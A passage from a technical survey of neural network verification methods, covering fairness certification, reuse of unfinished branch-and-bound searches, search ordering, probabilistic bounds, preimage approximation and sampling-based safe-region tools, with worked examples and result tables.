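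It does claim that HyFair certified two networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair everywhere. That cannot be right, because its own results list counterexamples that Fairify found on both networks, and FairQuant found thousands. Perhaps the solver reached its 100-second time limit without finding a counterexample, which does not prove fairness. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) avoids this mistake. Its tool, PyFair, searches two joined copies of a network path by path, reports the network as fair only after exploring every path, and treats a run that times out before then as inconclusive.

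Percentages in newer papers may also refer to people instead of the input space. *NNV3* (2026) reports that its fairness module verified 87% to 89% of cases on Adult Census, at less than a second each. These are shares of sampled individuals, so they can't be compared with FairQuant's figures. *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduced that module and found that when training made a network fairer by ordinary measurements, its verification results did not always improve correspondingly. The closest relative of FairQuant's approach is *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), which calculates the share of fair inputs for collections of decision trees instead of neural networks. In these collections, all inputs that follow the same paths get the same prediction.

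Other researchers change the network so that they can prove more about it. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a network that Fairify has verified as fair over the entire input space, then trains it in a way that preserves the proof. This leaves no part of the input space undecided, but it doesn't help with a network that someone has already trained and wants to keep.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method for repairing existing networks, and applies it to several, including some from Fairify and FairQuant. ProF takes 100 people from the training data and adjusts the network's weights until it can prove that changing a sensitive attribute does not affect the prediction for any of them. The proof covers only these people and their counterparts. For the rest of the input space, Ma and colleagues tested 100,000 random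 inputs. The share treated unfairly fell from 4.79% to 0.33% on average, while accuracy dropped by about 2 percentage points.

Their measurements before the repair also help estimate how much of the input space that FairQuant leaves undecided is in fact fair. In their Adult network, changing the gender altered the prediction for 0.65% of random inputs. The network is probably AC1, since both have an accuracy of 85.24%. FairQuant certified 90.68% of AC1's input space and left 9.31% undecided. If the networks are the same, roughly 93% of that undecided part is fair.

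## Saving and reusing unfinished branch-and-bound searches

FairQuant does not save the regions it abandons, so a user who gets more time has to run it again from the beginning. General-purpose verifiers usually don't save their unfinished work either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tools typically solve each query independently and discard information from earlier runs. This is wasteful because the unfinished work at any point in a branch-and-bound search is a list that a program could write to a file.

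### Open leaves as a checkpoint

A branch-and-bound search builds a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the subproblems the search has not split. A leaf is closed if the verifier has proved the property there, and open otherwise.

When the verifier splits on a neuron, one branch gets the inputs that switch the neuron on and the other gets the inputs that switch it off, so every input belongs to exactly one leaf. The property therefore holds for the original problem if and only if it holds at every leaf, which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma. Once the verifier has proved the property at the closed leaves, it only has to settle the open ones.

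Their example is a network with two inputs and four ReLU neurons, where the whole proof takes nine bounding calls. After seven calls, a tree of that shape looks like this, with A and B standing for two of the neurons:

```
whole problem             split on A
    A on                  split on B
        A on,  B on       closed
        A on,  B off      closed
    A off                 split on B
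        A off, B on       closed
        A off, B off      open
```

The checkpoint holds one unfinished leaf, in which neurons A and B are both off. A resumed run splits this leaf on a third neuron, C, and closes both halves with two more calls. A fresh run would need all nine calls.

The program doesn't have to save the upper part of the tree, because each leaf's list of neuron states records the path to it. At four bytes per entry, a million open leaves at a depth of 30 would take about 120 megabytes. A search that always continues with the newest subproblem has at most about one open leaf per level.

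Such a checkpoint is harder to turn into a coverage figure. Libra and FairQuant cut the input space into boxes, so they can compute each region's share of the space. A leaf defined by neuron states is generally not a box, and if the neurons are in later layers, it may consist of several separate pieces. A verifier that has closed 99% of its leaves may have covered almost all of the inputs or very few. Running the network on random inputs and noting which leaf each one falls into would give an estimate of the coverage.

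VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, gives no points for a timeout, so it offers no reward for saving any of this.

### What stays valid when the problem changes

A user may also want to reuse a search for a slightly different problem. What can be kept then depends on what has changed.

| Change | Closed leaves | Old splits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time limit | stay proved | usable |
| Narrower query, same network | stay proved | usable |
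| Wider or shifted query, same network | need a new check | usable as a starting point |
| Different weights, same layers | need a new check | usable as a starting point |

A query consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier must determine whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Elsaleh and colleagues say that a second query is narrower than the first, or refines it, if both concern the same network and the second query's allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are subsets of the first's. Any violation of the second query is then also a violation of the first, so if the first search proved that a leaf contains no violation, the second query has none there either.

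For example, a leaf that is closed when every pixel of an image may change by up to 0.1 stays closed when the limit drops to 0.05. If the limit rises to 0.2, the old proof doesn't cover the added inputs.

### Learned conflicts

When a verifier closes the leaf "A off, B on", it has proved that no violating input has this combination of neuron states. Elsaleh and colleagues call such a combination a conflict. Inputs with the combination may well exist, but they all satisfy the property.

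A conflict remains useful when a later search splits in a different order. Suppose a conflict rules out "A off, B on" and the new search splits on B first. In the branch where B is on, any violating input must also have A on, so the verifier can fix A without splitting on it. If another conflict rules out "A on, B on", the whole branch is closed. Elsaleh and colleagues added this reasoning to the verifier Marabou. At each node, a SAT solver, which handles constraints on true-or-false variables, compares the neuron states fixed so far with the stored conflicts and either rules out the node or derives further fixed states.

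For a narrower query, the verifier could also start from the old open leaves and skip every closed leaf at once. But it would then have to keep the old splits, which it chose for a larger set of inputs. If it reuses conflicts instead, it can choose new splits, though it has to rebuild the tree from the root.

One of the three experiments comes close to pay-as-you-go certification. Marabou gets 5 seconds for a query. If it times out, the procedure halves the input region along its widest dimension and gives each half 7.5 seconds, then 11.25 seconds after the next split, and so on. Each half reuses all the conflicts from the attempts on the larger regions that contain it. Libra's automatic tuning similarly cuts a difficult region and gives the parts a larger budget, but it keeps only the region from the failed attempt.

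The queries came from training a certificate that a controller docks a spacecraft safely. Of the 680 queries, 189 needed no splitting. On the other 491, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. The version with reuse solved all 491 within 20 minutes each, compared with 489 for the version without it.

The speedup is surprisingly large for so little reuse. On average the verifier recorded 7.9 conflicts, which ruled out a node or fixed a neuron only 1.7 times. This may be because a single use near the root can remove a large part of the search tree. Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so that it can keep the encoded network in memory between queries. If the version without reuse lacked this change, part of the speedup comes from the change rather than from reusing conflicts.

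Each half in this procedure is a box, so the procedure could report the share of the input region settled so far, but it only combines the results into one verdict.

The second experiment used binary search to find how much an image can change before its label does, testing a different limit on the change at each step. Conflicts found at a larger limit are also valid at a smaller one, but not the other way round, so each query reused conflicts only from queries with larger limits. With this reuse, the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000 handwritten digits, and the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

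The third looked for small sets of pixels that determine a traffic-sign classification by themselves. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those, the final sets were only slightly smaller with reuse (844 pixels on average instead of 849), but after about 20 seconds the search with reuse tended to reach small sets sooner.

Elsaleh and colleagues store conflicts without shortening them, which limits their effect. In a network with n neurons, a conflict of k states rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ activation patterns, so each unnecessary state halves that number.

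α,β-CROWN does shorten them, but uses them within a single run. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, describe the method, called BICCOS. It gives each neuron a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and turns every closed leaf into an inequality. For the leaf "A off, B on", this is

z_B − z_A ≤ 0,

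which excludes z_B = 1 with z_A = 0 and allows the other three combinations. The bounding step lets z take values between 0 and 1, so the inequality can tighten the bounds at an open leaf even before the search has split on A or B there. BICCOS then tries to drop neurons from the inequality. If having B on is enough to prove the property, it can leave out A and exclude twice as many patterns. It also grows many shallow trees before the main search, just to collect such inequalities.

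These inequalities hold for the whole problem, so they would remain valid in a resumed run. A checkpoint containing only the open leaves would omit them, so the resumed run might start with looser bounds than the interrupted one had.

### IVAN: keeping the splits when the weights change

Developers often change a network slightly after verifying it, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster (quantisation). The old proofs apply only to the old weights, so a verifier has to check every leaf again. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits from the first search, on the assumption that splits that helped with the original network will also help with the changed one.

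The simplest version starts the new proof at the leaves of the old tree. A tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, and a search from scratch bounds them all. In the best case, every old leaf closes again and starting there takes only k bounding calls, which saves almost half. In the example, it takes five calls instead of nine.

IVAN saves more work by first removing splits that achieved little. It scores each split by the bound's improvement in the branch that improved less. For example, if a node had a bound of −7 and its two branches had bounds of −6.9 and −2, the score is 0.1. When the score falls below a threshold, IVAN deletes the split, attaches the subtree under the less-improved branch directly to the node, and discards the rest. It keeps that subtree because the branch's bound is closer to the node's own, so the later splits there should suit the node best.

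In the example, IVAN removes the split on A and keeps the part where A was off. The new leaves are "B on", "B off, C on" and "B off, C off". They still cover every input, and all three close for the changed network, so the proof takes three calls instead of nine. If a leaf fails to close, IVAN splits it further, choosing the neuron by a weighted sum of the usual heuristic and the scores from the old proof.

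Pruning would be a poor way to resume an unfinished search on the same network. In the tree with seven nodes, removing the split on A would merge the closed leaf "A on, B off" with the open leaf "A off, B off", so the verifier would have to prove the closed part again. IVAN has to recheck everything anyway, so this is not a drawback there.

There is one case where the old tree is guaranteed to work. Suppose only the weights of the last layer change, by a matrix E, and the property says that a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights c, is at least zero. If the numbers entering the last layer form a vector of length at most η, the change moves the sum by at most ‖c‖ · ‖E‖ · η. A tree that proved the property with a margin m (the lowest bound at any leaf) therefore still proves it if

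‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖c‖ · η).

For a property that compares two outputs, ‖c‖ = √2, so with m = 0.4 and η = 10 the limit is about 0.028. Ugare and colleagues leave bounds for changes in other layers to future work.

They tested IVAN on local robustness for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows speedups over a search from scratch for three of the five networks. "New order" means starting from the root but using the old scores to choose splits.

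| Network | Bits per weight | Old leaves only | New order only | Full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,244 neurons | 16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,244 neurons | 8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,756 neurons | 16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,756 neurons | 8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

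Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and all the speedups are smaller there except one. In one case, starting from the old leaves was slower than starting over, since IVAN has to check all of them even if a fresh search would have needed fewer. (The 2.51 in the first row is more than halving the number of calls can explain. Calls at deep leaves are presumably faster, because more neurons are already fixed.)

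The gains come mostly from hard problems. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup, after IVAN had pruned a tree of 345 nodes to one with 14 leaves. Easy problems, with trees of a few nodes, took slightly longer. The method also works when the verifier splits the input space into boxes, as Libra and FairQuant do. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, IVAN made verification 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights.

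When Ugare and colleagues instead changed every weight at random by 2%, the speedups ranged from 1.29 to 1.97. With changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh search on four of the five networks because the old splits now guided the search poorly. All these figures leave out the time for the first proof, so they matter most to someone who verifies many versions of one network.

### Saved leaves in verified explanations

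The same idea can speed up a series of queries about one network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses it to find which pixels of an image are responsible for its classification. The paper's tool, FaVeX, searches for pixels that can all change by up to a fixed amount without altering the label. It starts with large groups and later adds one pixel at a time. Each addition requires another call to the verifier.

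Each of these queries usually covers more inputs than the last, because the pixels already proved stay free to vary when the next pixel is added. Closing a leaf in one query therefore does not prove it for the next. Like IVAN, FaVeX keeps only the neuron states that define each leaf, and it starts the next search by bounding every saved leaf, including those that were closed.

In the published algorithm, a search that runs out of time also saves its unresolved leaves for the next query. But the pseudocode mistakenly omits the subproblem being processed when time runs out, because it has already removed that subproblem from the list and never puts it back. A later search that starts from the saved leaves could therefore declare the network robust without checking that subproblem.

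The implementation avoids the problem because it never uses leaves saved at a timeout. When FaVeX adds pixels one at a time, it discards those leaves, and when it tests groups, it goes back to the leaves from before the timeout. De Palma and colleagues explain that inheriting leaves from a timed-out search would probably make the next search time out too. This is reasonable when every leaf needs a new check and the next query has no more time than the last. It doesn't apply when a user continues the same query with a larger budget, because the closed leaves stay proved.

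Reusing leaves helped on small networks. On one with 100 hidden neurons, it cut the average time per image from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for CIFAR-10, a speedup of more than 1.7 times in both cases. On two convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, it changed the times by no more than about 1.5%. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Most of FaVeX's overall speedup, which was up to 16-fold on small networks, came from a faster search for counterexamples.

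A large store of leaves can slow the search down. With k inherited leaves, the verifier makes at least k bounding calls before it can prove anything. A fresh search that needs m leaves makes 2m − 1 calls. Inheriting leaves therefore saves calls only if a fresh tree would have more than about k/2 leaves.

For this reason, FaVeX caps the number of leaves a search can reuse. If the previous search ended with more, the new search starts from scratch. The table shows the average time per image for three caps.

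| Network and images | Cap of 25 leaves | Cap of 500 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, traffic signs | 41 s | 29 s | 30 s |
| About 25,000 neurons, MNIST | 613 s | 629 s | 786 s |
| About 230,000 neurons, MNIST | 4,447 s | 4,890 s | 4,659 s |

On the small network, a cap of 25 discards useful leaves and makes the search about 40% slower than a cap of 500. On the middle network, keeping every leaf takes 28% longer than keeping at most 25. The last row averages only three images, so its uneven pattern may not be meaningful.

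De Palma and colleagues had to modify the code of OVAL, the verifier they used, to store leaves at all.

### Which open leaf to explore first

The order in which a verifier works through its open leaves matters most when the property is false. The search ends at the first violation, so a verifier that starts with a leaf containing one can stop almost immediately. To prove a property, it has to close every leaf regardless of the order.

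Plain branch and bound takes subproblems in the order in which they arose. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which prefers the leaves most likely to contain a violation. It scores an open leaf by

λ · (depth / number of neurons) + (1 − λ) · (bound / lowest bound).

A very negative bound suggests that a branch contains a violation. Depth also suggests a violation, because the verifier approximates less after many splits, so a bound that is still negative is less likely to be a false alarm. ABONN also gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited, in case the scores are misleading.

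In practice, the depth term is almost certainly tiny. With the default λ = 0.5, a leaf at depth 30 in a network of 4,852 neurons gets 0.003 points for its depth and up to 0.5 for its bound. Fukuda and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best and concluded that both terms matter. But changing λ also changes the weight of the bound relative to the bonus for rarely visited branches, which could explain why 0.5 worked best.

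In a test on 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, ABONN solved 397, α,β-CROWN 249 and plain branch and bound 230. ABONN's whole advantage over plain branch and bound came from the three CIFAR-10 networks, where it solved 248 problems and plain branch and bound solved 76. On the two MNIST networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer, 149 against 154.

As expected, ABONN gained most on problems where the property was false. When the property was true, it took about as long as plain search on the smaller MNIST network but was faster on the deepest CIFAR-10 network. Changing the order of the search should not by itself save time on true properties. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that visiting leaves in a different order led the verifier to choose better splits.

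Zhang and colleagues use the same score in their tool, Oliva. Its greedy version always follows the branch with the highest score. On their small example, it goes straight to the branch with the real counterexample and needs five bounding calls instead of seven. A second version is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes fewer random choices as it proceeds. If one run misses a violation, another with different random choices may find it. On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

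An order that finds violations early can be bad for coverage. If one open leaf has a bound of −0.1 and another has −5, ABONN and Oliva tend to pick the −5 leaf, though the −0.1 leaf would probably close after fewer splits. A user who wants to certify as much as possible before time runs out would rather start with the nearly proved leaves, and among those, the ones that contain the most inputs.

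## Bounds on a probability that tighten as computation continues

A search that aims for coverage can also determine how probable it is that a property holds for an input drawn from a distribution the user specifies. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls this probabilistic verification. A conventional verifier checks whether the property always holds, so it would stop after finding one violation. Probabilistic verification might instead show that a collision-avoidance network breaks a safety rule in between 1% and 2% of situations.

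### A lower and an upper bound at any moment

Let p be the probability that the property holds. The certified regions together have some probability ℓ, and the falsified ones have some probability h. The property holds everywhere in the certified regions and nowhere in the falsified ones, so

ℓ ≤ p ≤ 1 − h.

The gap between the bounds is the probability of the undecided regions, so deciding another region can only narrow it. FairQuant's running percentages are the special case in which all inputs are equally likely.

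Often the user only needs to know whether p reaches some threshold. The analysis can then stop as soon as the threshold lies outside the interval. With 60% certified and 5% falsified, p reaches a threshold of 50% but not one of 96%, regardless of the results for the remaining 35%.

For example, we compare the oldest applicants (a = 1) with the youngest (a = 0) in Libra's credit network and ask whether it satisfies demographic parity, which requires one group's approval rate to be at least γ times the other's. Boetius and colleagues call γ = 0.8 a common choice. We assume that small loans are more popular than large ones, with a share 1 − (1 − m)² of applicants in both groups asking for less than m.

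The network approves a request if the score 1.16·x21 + 0.07·x22 − 0.90 is above zero. In both groups this score falls steadily as the amount rises, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range on any region. In each round, we halve the undecided region of each group.

| Round | Oldest: undecided amounts | Oldest: approval rate | Youngest: undecided amounts | Youngest: approval rate | Ratio of the rates |
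|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.938 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.938 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.75 to 0.859 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.984 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.873 |

In round 2, for instance, the score of the oldest applicants lies between −0.88 and −0.42 for amounts from 0.75 to 1. The network refuses all of these requests, which make up 6.25% of the total, so the upper bound drops to 0.938. The highest possible ratio in each row is the oldest group's upper bound divided by the youngest group's lower bound.

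Three rounds are enough to establish that the network fails a requirement of 0.9, so the analysis could stop there. They don't settle whether it meets a requirement of 0.8. Three more rounds lower the upper bound on the ratio to 0.795, so the network fails that requirement too. The true ratio is about 0.784.

Boetius and colleagues prefer this kind of property to dependency fairness, because a developer can satisfy dependency fairness trivially by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network. The network may still infer age or race from other inputs, but Libra would have no sensitive input to check. Demographic parity, however, can hold even when a network treats many individuals differently because of their age. For example, a network could refuse large loans to young people and small loans to old people, yet approve both groups at the same rate.

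### Branch and bound with probabilities

The tool by Boetius and colleagues, PV, computes each probability like this:

1. Put the whole input space on a list, and set the lower bound to 0 and the upper bound to 1.
2. Take the regions with the highest probability off the list, as many as the hardware can process at once.
3. Bound the network's output on each of them with CROWN, which, like DeepPoly, uses linear formulas.
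4. If a region is certified, add its probability to the lower bound. If it is falsified, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
5. Report the two bounds.
6. Split the undecided regions, put the pieces on the list and go back to step 2.

For demographic parity, PV runs four copies of this loop, two for each group. One bounds the probability of belonging to the group, and the other bounds the probability of belonging to the group and being approved. Whenever a copy produces new bounds, PV combines them with the others using interval arithmetic and stops if the result shows whether parity holds.

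Analyzing the most probable region first suits a user who wants coverage, since settling that region would narrow the gap between the bounds the most. However, this rule doesn't account for how close a region is to being settled.

Step 4 requires the exact probability of a box. This is easy to calculate when the inputs are independent, and also for many distributions where they are dependent, including Bayesian networks, which describe how some inputs influence others. PV also handles unbounded inputs by cutting their range at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the remaining open-ended piece becomes less and less probable.

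PV would be easy to resume. Resuming it requires only the two bounds and the list of undecided boxes, because settled regions are already counted in the bounds. The drawback is that PV keeps no record of where the violations are, whereas Libra reports their locations.

### When the bounds converge, and how fast

Boetius and colleagues prove that both bounds converge to p under four conditions:

- The output bounds become exact as a region shrinks to a point, which is true of interval arithmetic and CROWN.
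- The splitting rule eventually cuts every input.
- The selection rule eventually reaches every region with a positive probability.
- The probability that an input lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property is zero.

The interval closes in on p because every input off the boundary eventually falls in a region small enough for the output bounds to decide it. Only inputs on the boundary can stay undecided forever, and by the last condition the boundary has probability zero. Deciding whether p reaches a threshold also requires that p differ from the threshold, since otherwise the interval would keep shrinking around the threshold without ever excluding it.

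The proof does not cover the version of PV used in the experiments. That version cuts the input expected to give the largest improvement, so it could never cut some inputs. A variant that periodically cuts the longest side meets the second condition, and Boetius and colleagues found it about equally fast. They also leave rounding errors for later work.

The theorem does not establish how quickly the bounds tighten. The next table shows bounds on the share of inputs for which an ACAS Xu network violates a safety property.

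| Network and property | 10 s | 1 min | 10 min | 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 4,3, property 2 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0.96% to 1.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| Network 5,8, property 2 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.90% to 2.66% | 1.97% to 2.57% |
| Network 2,9, property 8 | 0% to 75.92% | 0% to 57.82% | 0% to 34.30% | 0% to 15.23% |
| Network 1,9, property 7 | 0% to 98.71% | 0% to 87.29% | 0% to 51.66% | 0% to 30.45% |

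For the first two rows, ProVe_SLR, a tool that calculates the share exactly, took 8 hours 46 minutes to get 1.43% and 4 hours 35 minutes to get 2.20%, on a faster computer. PV had both within about a third of a percentage point after an hour. In the other two rows, after an hour PV had neither found a region that violates the property everywhere nor shown that violations are rare.

A rough calculation explains the slow progress. With d inputs, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions. If we cut the space into boxes of width w, about (1/w)^(d−1) of them straddle the boundary, and they fill a share of the space proportional to w. Halving the undecided share therefore takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so each halving should take 16 times as long. Going from one minute to one hour should then shrink the gap to 60^(−1/4), or 36%, of its earlier size.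 It shrank to between 35% and 39% in three of the four rows, and to 26% for network 2,9.

By this estimate, the number of inputs matters far more than the number of neurons, and another experiment suggests the same. Boetius and colleagues trained networks on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using between one and eight variables. With ten neurons and four variables, PV took 3 minutes 39 seconds to determine whether the network satisfied demographic parity. With seven variables it took 22 minutes, and with eight it had not finished after an hour. Enlarging the four-variable network to as many as 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time. The larger networks were no more accurate, though, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated. For up to three variables, trying every combination of values was faster than PV.

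PV is much faster than the earlier sound tools. FairSquare, a fairness verifier from 2017, took a median of 44 seconds on problems that PV solved in 4 seconds, and PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit. The networks in that test had only one or two neurons. On 125 ACAS Xu robustness problems, PV narrowed the gap between its bounds to 0.1 percentage points in 21 seconds on average. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem, according to its developers, although for different inputs.

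The FairSquare results can also depend heavily on the input distribution. The original distributions gave some probability to negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted them to realistic values, one network that had been judged fair was unfair under both distributions with dependent inputs. One of the checks had taken 56 seconds but now gave no answer within 15 minutes, probably because more of the distribution lay near a complicated part of the boundary.

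### Certifying part of a region with polytopes

Like FairQuant, PV counts a box only after settling the whole box. CROWN's lower bound is a linear function of the inputs, and the property is guaranteed to hold wherever that function is positive. PV uses only the function's minimum over the box, so it doesn't count the part of an unsettled box where the function is positive.

The credit example shows what this wastes. After round 3, the oldest applicants' undecided region runs from 0.5 to 0.625. All four neurons are on there, so the formula for the score is exact:

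1.056 − 1.973c,

which is positive for c below 0.535. This immediately gives an approval rate of 0.784. For the youngest applicants, the formula is exact before the first cut. Keeping the formulas would therefore have settled the requirement of 0.8 after three rounds instead of six.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a tool that approximates a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given kind of output, such as "brake". Each linear formula cuts off part of a region along a flat plane, leaving a polytope, a shape with flat sides. An under-approximation is a union of polytopes inside the preimage, so every input in it leads to that output, and its size gives a lower bound on the output's probability. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so its size gives an upper bound.

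PREMAP starts with one polytope for the whole input space. In each step, it picks the subregion where the polytope misses the largest part of the preimage, splits it and computes a new polytope for each half. It stops when the union of the polytopes reaches a target volume or after a set number of steps. A user can also stop it at any time and keep a valid result.

Much of PREMAP's precision comes from adjusting the formulas. For an undetermined neuron with incoming sum z, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for ReLU(z). A robustness verifier sets α to get the best worst-case bound, whereas PREMAP sets it to make the polytope as large as possible, which suits coverage better.

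Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting a subregion never reduces the volume of the under-approximation, as long as this adjustment doesn't interfere. Even with the adjustment, a program could guarantee this by keeping the old polytope, cut in two, whenever the new ones are smaller, since the old one is still valid.

PREMAP can split on either an input or the state of a neuron. Splitting on an input works better for small control tasks because one split can fix the states of several neurons. In one such task, Dubins Rejoin, where a craft has to join another in formation, PREMAP reached the target with 2 polytopes in 4 seconds when it split on inputs, compared with 226 polytopes in 35 seconds when it split on neurons. Images have too many inputs for this, so PREMAP splits on neurons for image tasks.

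The table shows the share of the preimage that the under-approximation covered when PREMAP stopped. The target was 90% in the first row and 75% for the control tasks and the noisy digits.

| Task | Share of the preimage | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, average of nine networks | 90.8% | 15 | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole, narrow range of speeds | 76.6% | 25 | 13 s |
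| Balancing a pole, range twice as wide | 75.5% | 66 | 31 s |
| Handwritten digit, every pixel ± 0.07 | 75.6% | 40 | 29 s |
| Handwritten digit, every pixel ± 0.09 | 75.1% | 563 | 6 min 6 s |
| Handwritten digit, any change to 7 × 7 pixels in a corner | 86.1% | 7 | 6 s |
| Handwritten digit, any change to 8 × 7 pixels in a corner | 21.4% | 954 | 11 min 17 s |

An exact method needed 1 hour 46 minutes and 131 polytopes for the aircraft task in the first row. A user who accepts nine tenths of the preimage gets a result about 600 times as fast. A small increase in size can make a problem too hard. Between the last two rows, seven more pixels multiplied the time by more than 100 and reduced the share from 86% to 21%.

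### How certain the volumes are

PREMAP proves its polytopes correct, but the percentages in the table are estimates. Calculating a polytope's volume exactly takes a lot of computation, so PREMAP draws random inputs and counts how many fall inside.

This matters most when the estimate is 100%. Zhang and colleagues report a digit for which α,β-CROWN gave no answer in 267 seconds, while PREMAP covered 100% of the allowed changes in 3 seconds with two polytopes. They add that the 100% figure holds only "up to sampling error". Thousands of random samples can all miss a small part of a region with 784 inputs, and one misclassified image there would make the robustness claim false. The result therefore does not settle whether the network is robust on this digit, which α,β-CROWN had also left open.

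The successor, PREMAP2, adds error margins to the volume estimates. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that the original tool draws one large set of samples at the start and divides it at every split. After ten even splits, a subregion has about a thousandth of the samples. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a subregion has too few. It then calculates the margin by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the volumes many times from random selections of its samples and measuring the spread of the results. With 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks.

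However, bootstrapping does not help when 100% of the samples lie inside the polytopes, because any random selection of them will too, and the interval will have zero width.

PREMAP2 also accepts inputs that are not equally likely, by giving each sample a weight. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the estimate is only as good as those few. The effective number of samples is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

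If 20 of 2,000 samples have equal weight and the others have almost none, this comes to about 20.

Björklund and colleagues gave each run 10 minutes. On the control tasks, with both tools splitting on neurons, PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast as the original. When a patch of an image could change in any way, it finished about three times as many non-trivial cases within that limit. Unlike the original, it also handles convolutional networks, the usual design for images. The speedup comes largely from a better choice of neurons to split. The original gave priority to neurons that divide the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 gives priority to those whose approximation loses the most precision.

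Both algorithms return only the polytopes. A resumable version would also have to save each subregion with the splits that produced it.

### Safe regions that hold with stated confidence

With ε-ProVe, the sizes are exact, but it is uncertain whether the property holds. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari et al., 2023) introduced the tool, which produces a list of boxes in which a network is safe. For each box, it estimates the range of outputs from a random sample of inputs instead of computing bounds that no output can exceed. If the whole estimated range is safe, ε-ProVe adds the box to the list. If the whole range is unsafe, it discards the box, and otherwise it splits it. Boxes that are still mixed at the minimum size ε stay off the list, much as Libra excludes regions at its size limit, which can leave out safe inputs but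 cannot add unsafe ones.

The statistics behind this are simple. Suppose we draw n random inputs from a box and note the lowest output. The probability that at least a share R of the box has outputs above that value is

1 − Rⁿ.

To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of a box is safe, we need about 1,380 samples, all with safe outputs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which is why sampling scales so well.

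Even with complete confidence, the statement would allow up to 0.5% of the box to be unsafe. The confidence also applies to each box separately, so if the list has 1,000 boxes, the probability that the statement is true of all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Doubling the sample to about 2,760 per box raises that probability to 99.9%, because Rⁿ falls exponentially as n grows.

ε-ProVe is therefore not sound, and Boetius and colleagues call such tools "probably sound". They compared it with PV on 36 ACAS Xu networks, using the upper bounds that each tool gave on the share of violations. Within a minute, PV's bound was lower on 16 networks, and on 13 of these PV got there before ε-ProVe had finished. On the other 20, ε-ProVe gave the lower bound. (Small differences mean little here. For network 4,3, the paper gives ε-ProVe's result once as 3.61% in 65 seconds and once as 2.43% in 41 seconds.)

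On four networks, ε-ProVe reported 0.00% after one second, while PV's upper bounds were still between 0.54% and 1.37% after a minute. ε-ProVe's answer is more useful as a first estimate, but PV's bound is safer to rely on for a property that must never fail, since sampling can easily miss very rare violations.

### Compact proofs, where a larger budget buys a different proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) also proves a lower bound on a probability, in this case a network's accuracy, but its proofs do not grow region by region. The networks are small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and have to output the largest of K input numbers. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving the bound across 151 trained networks.

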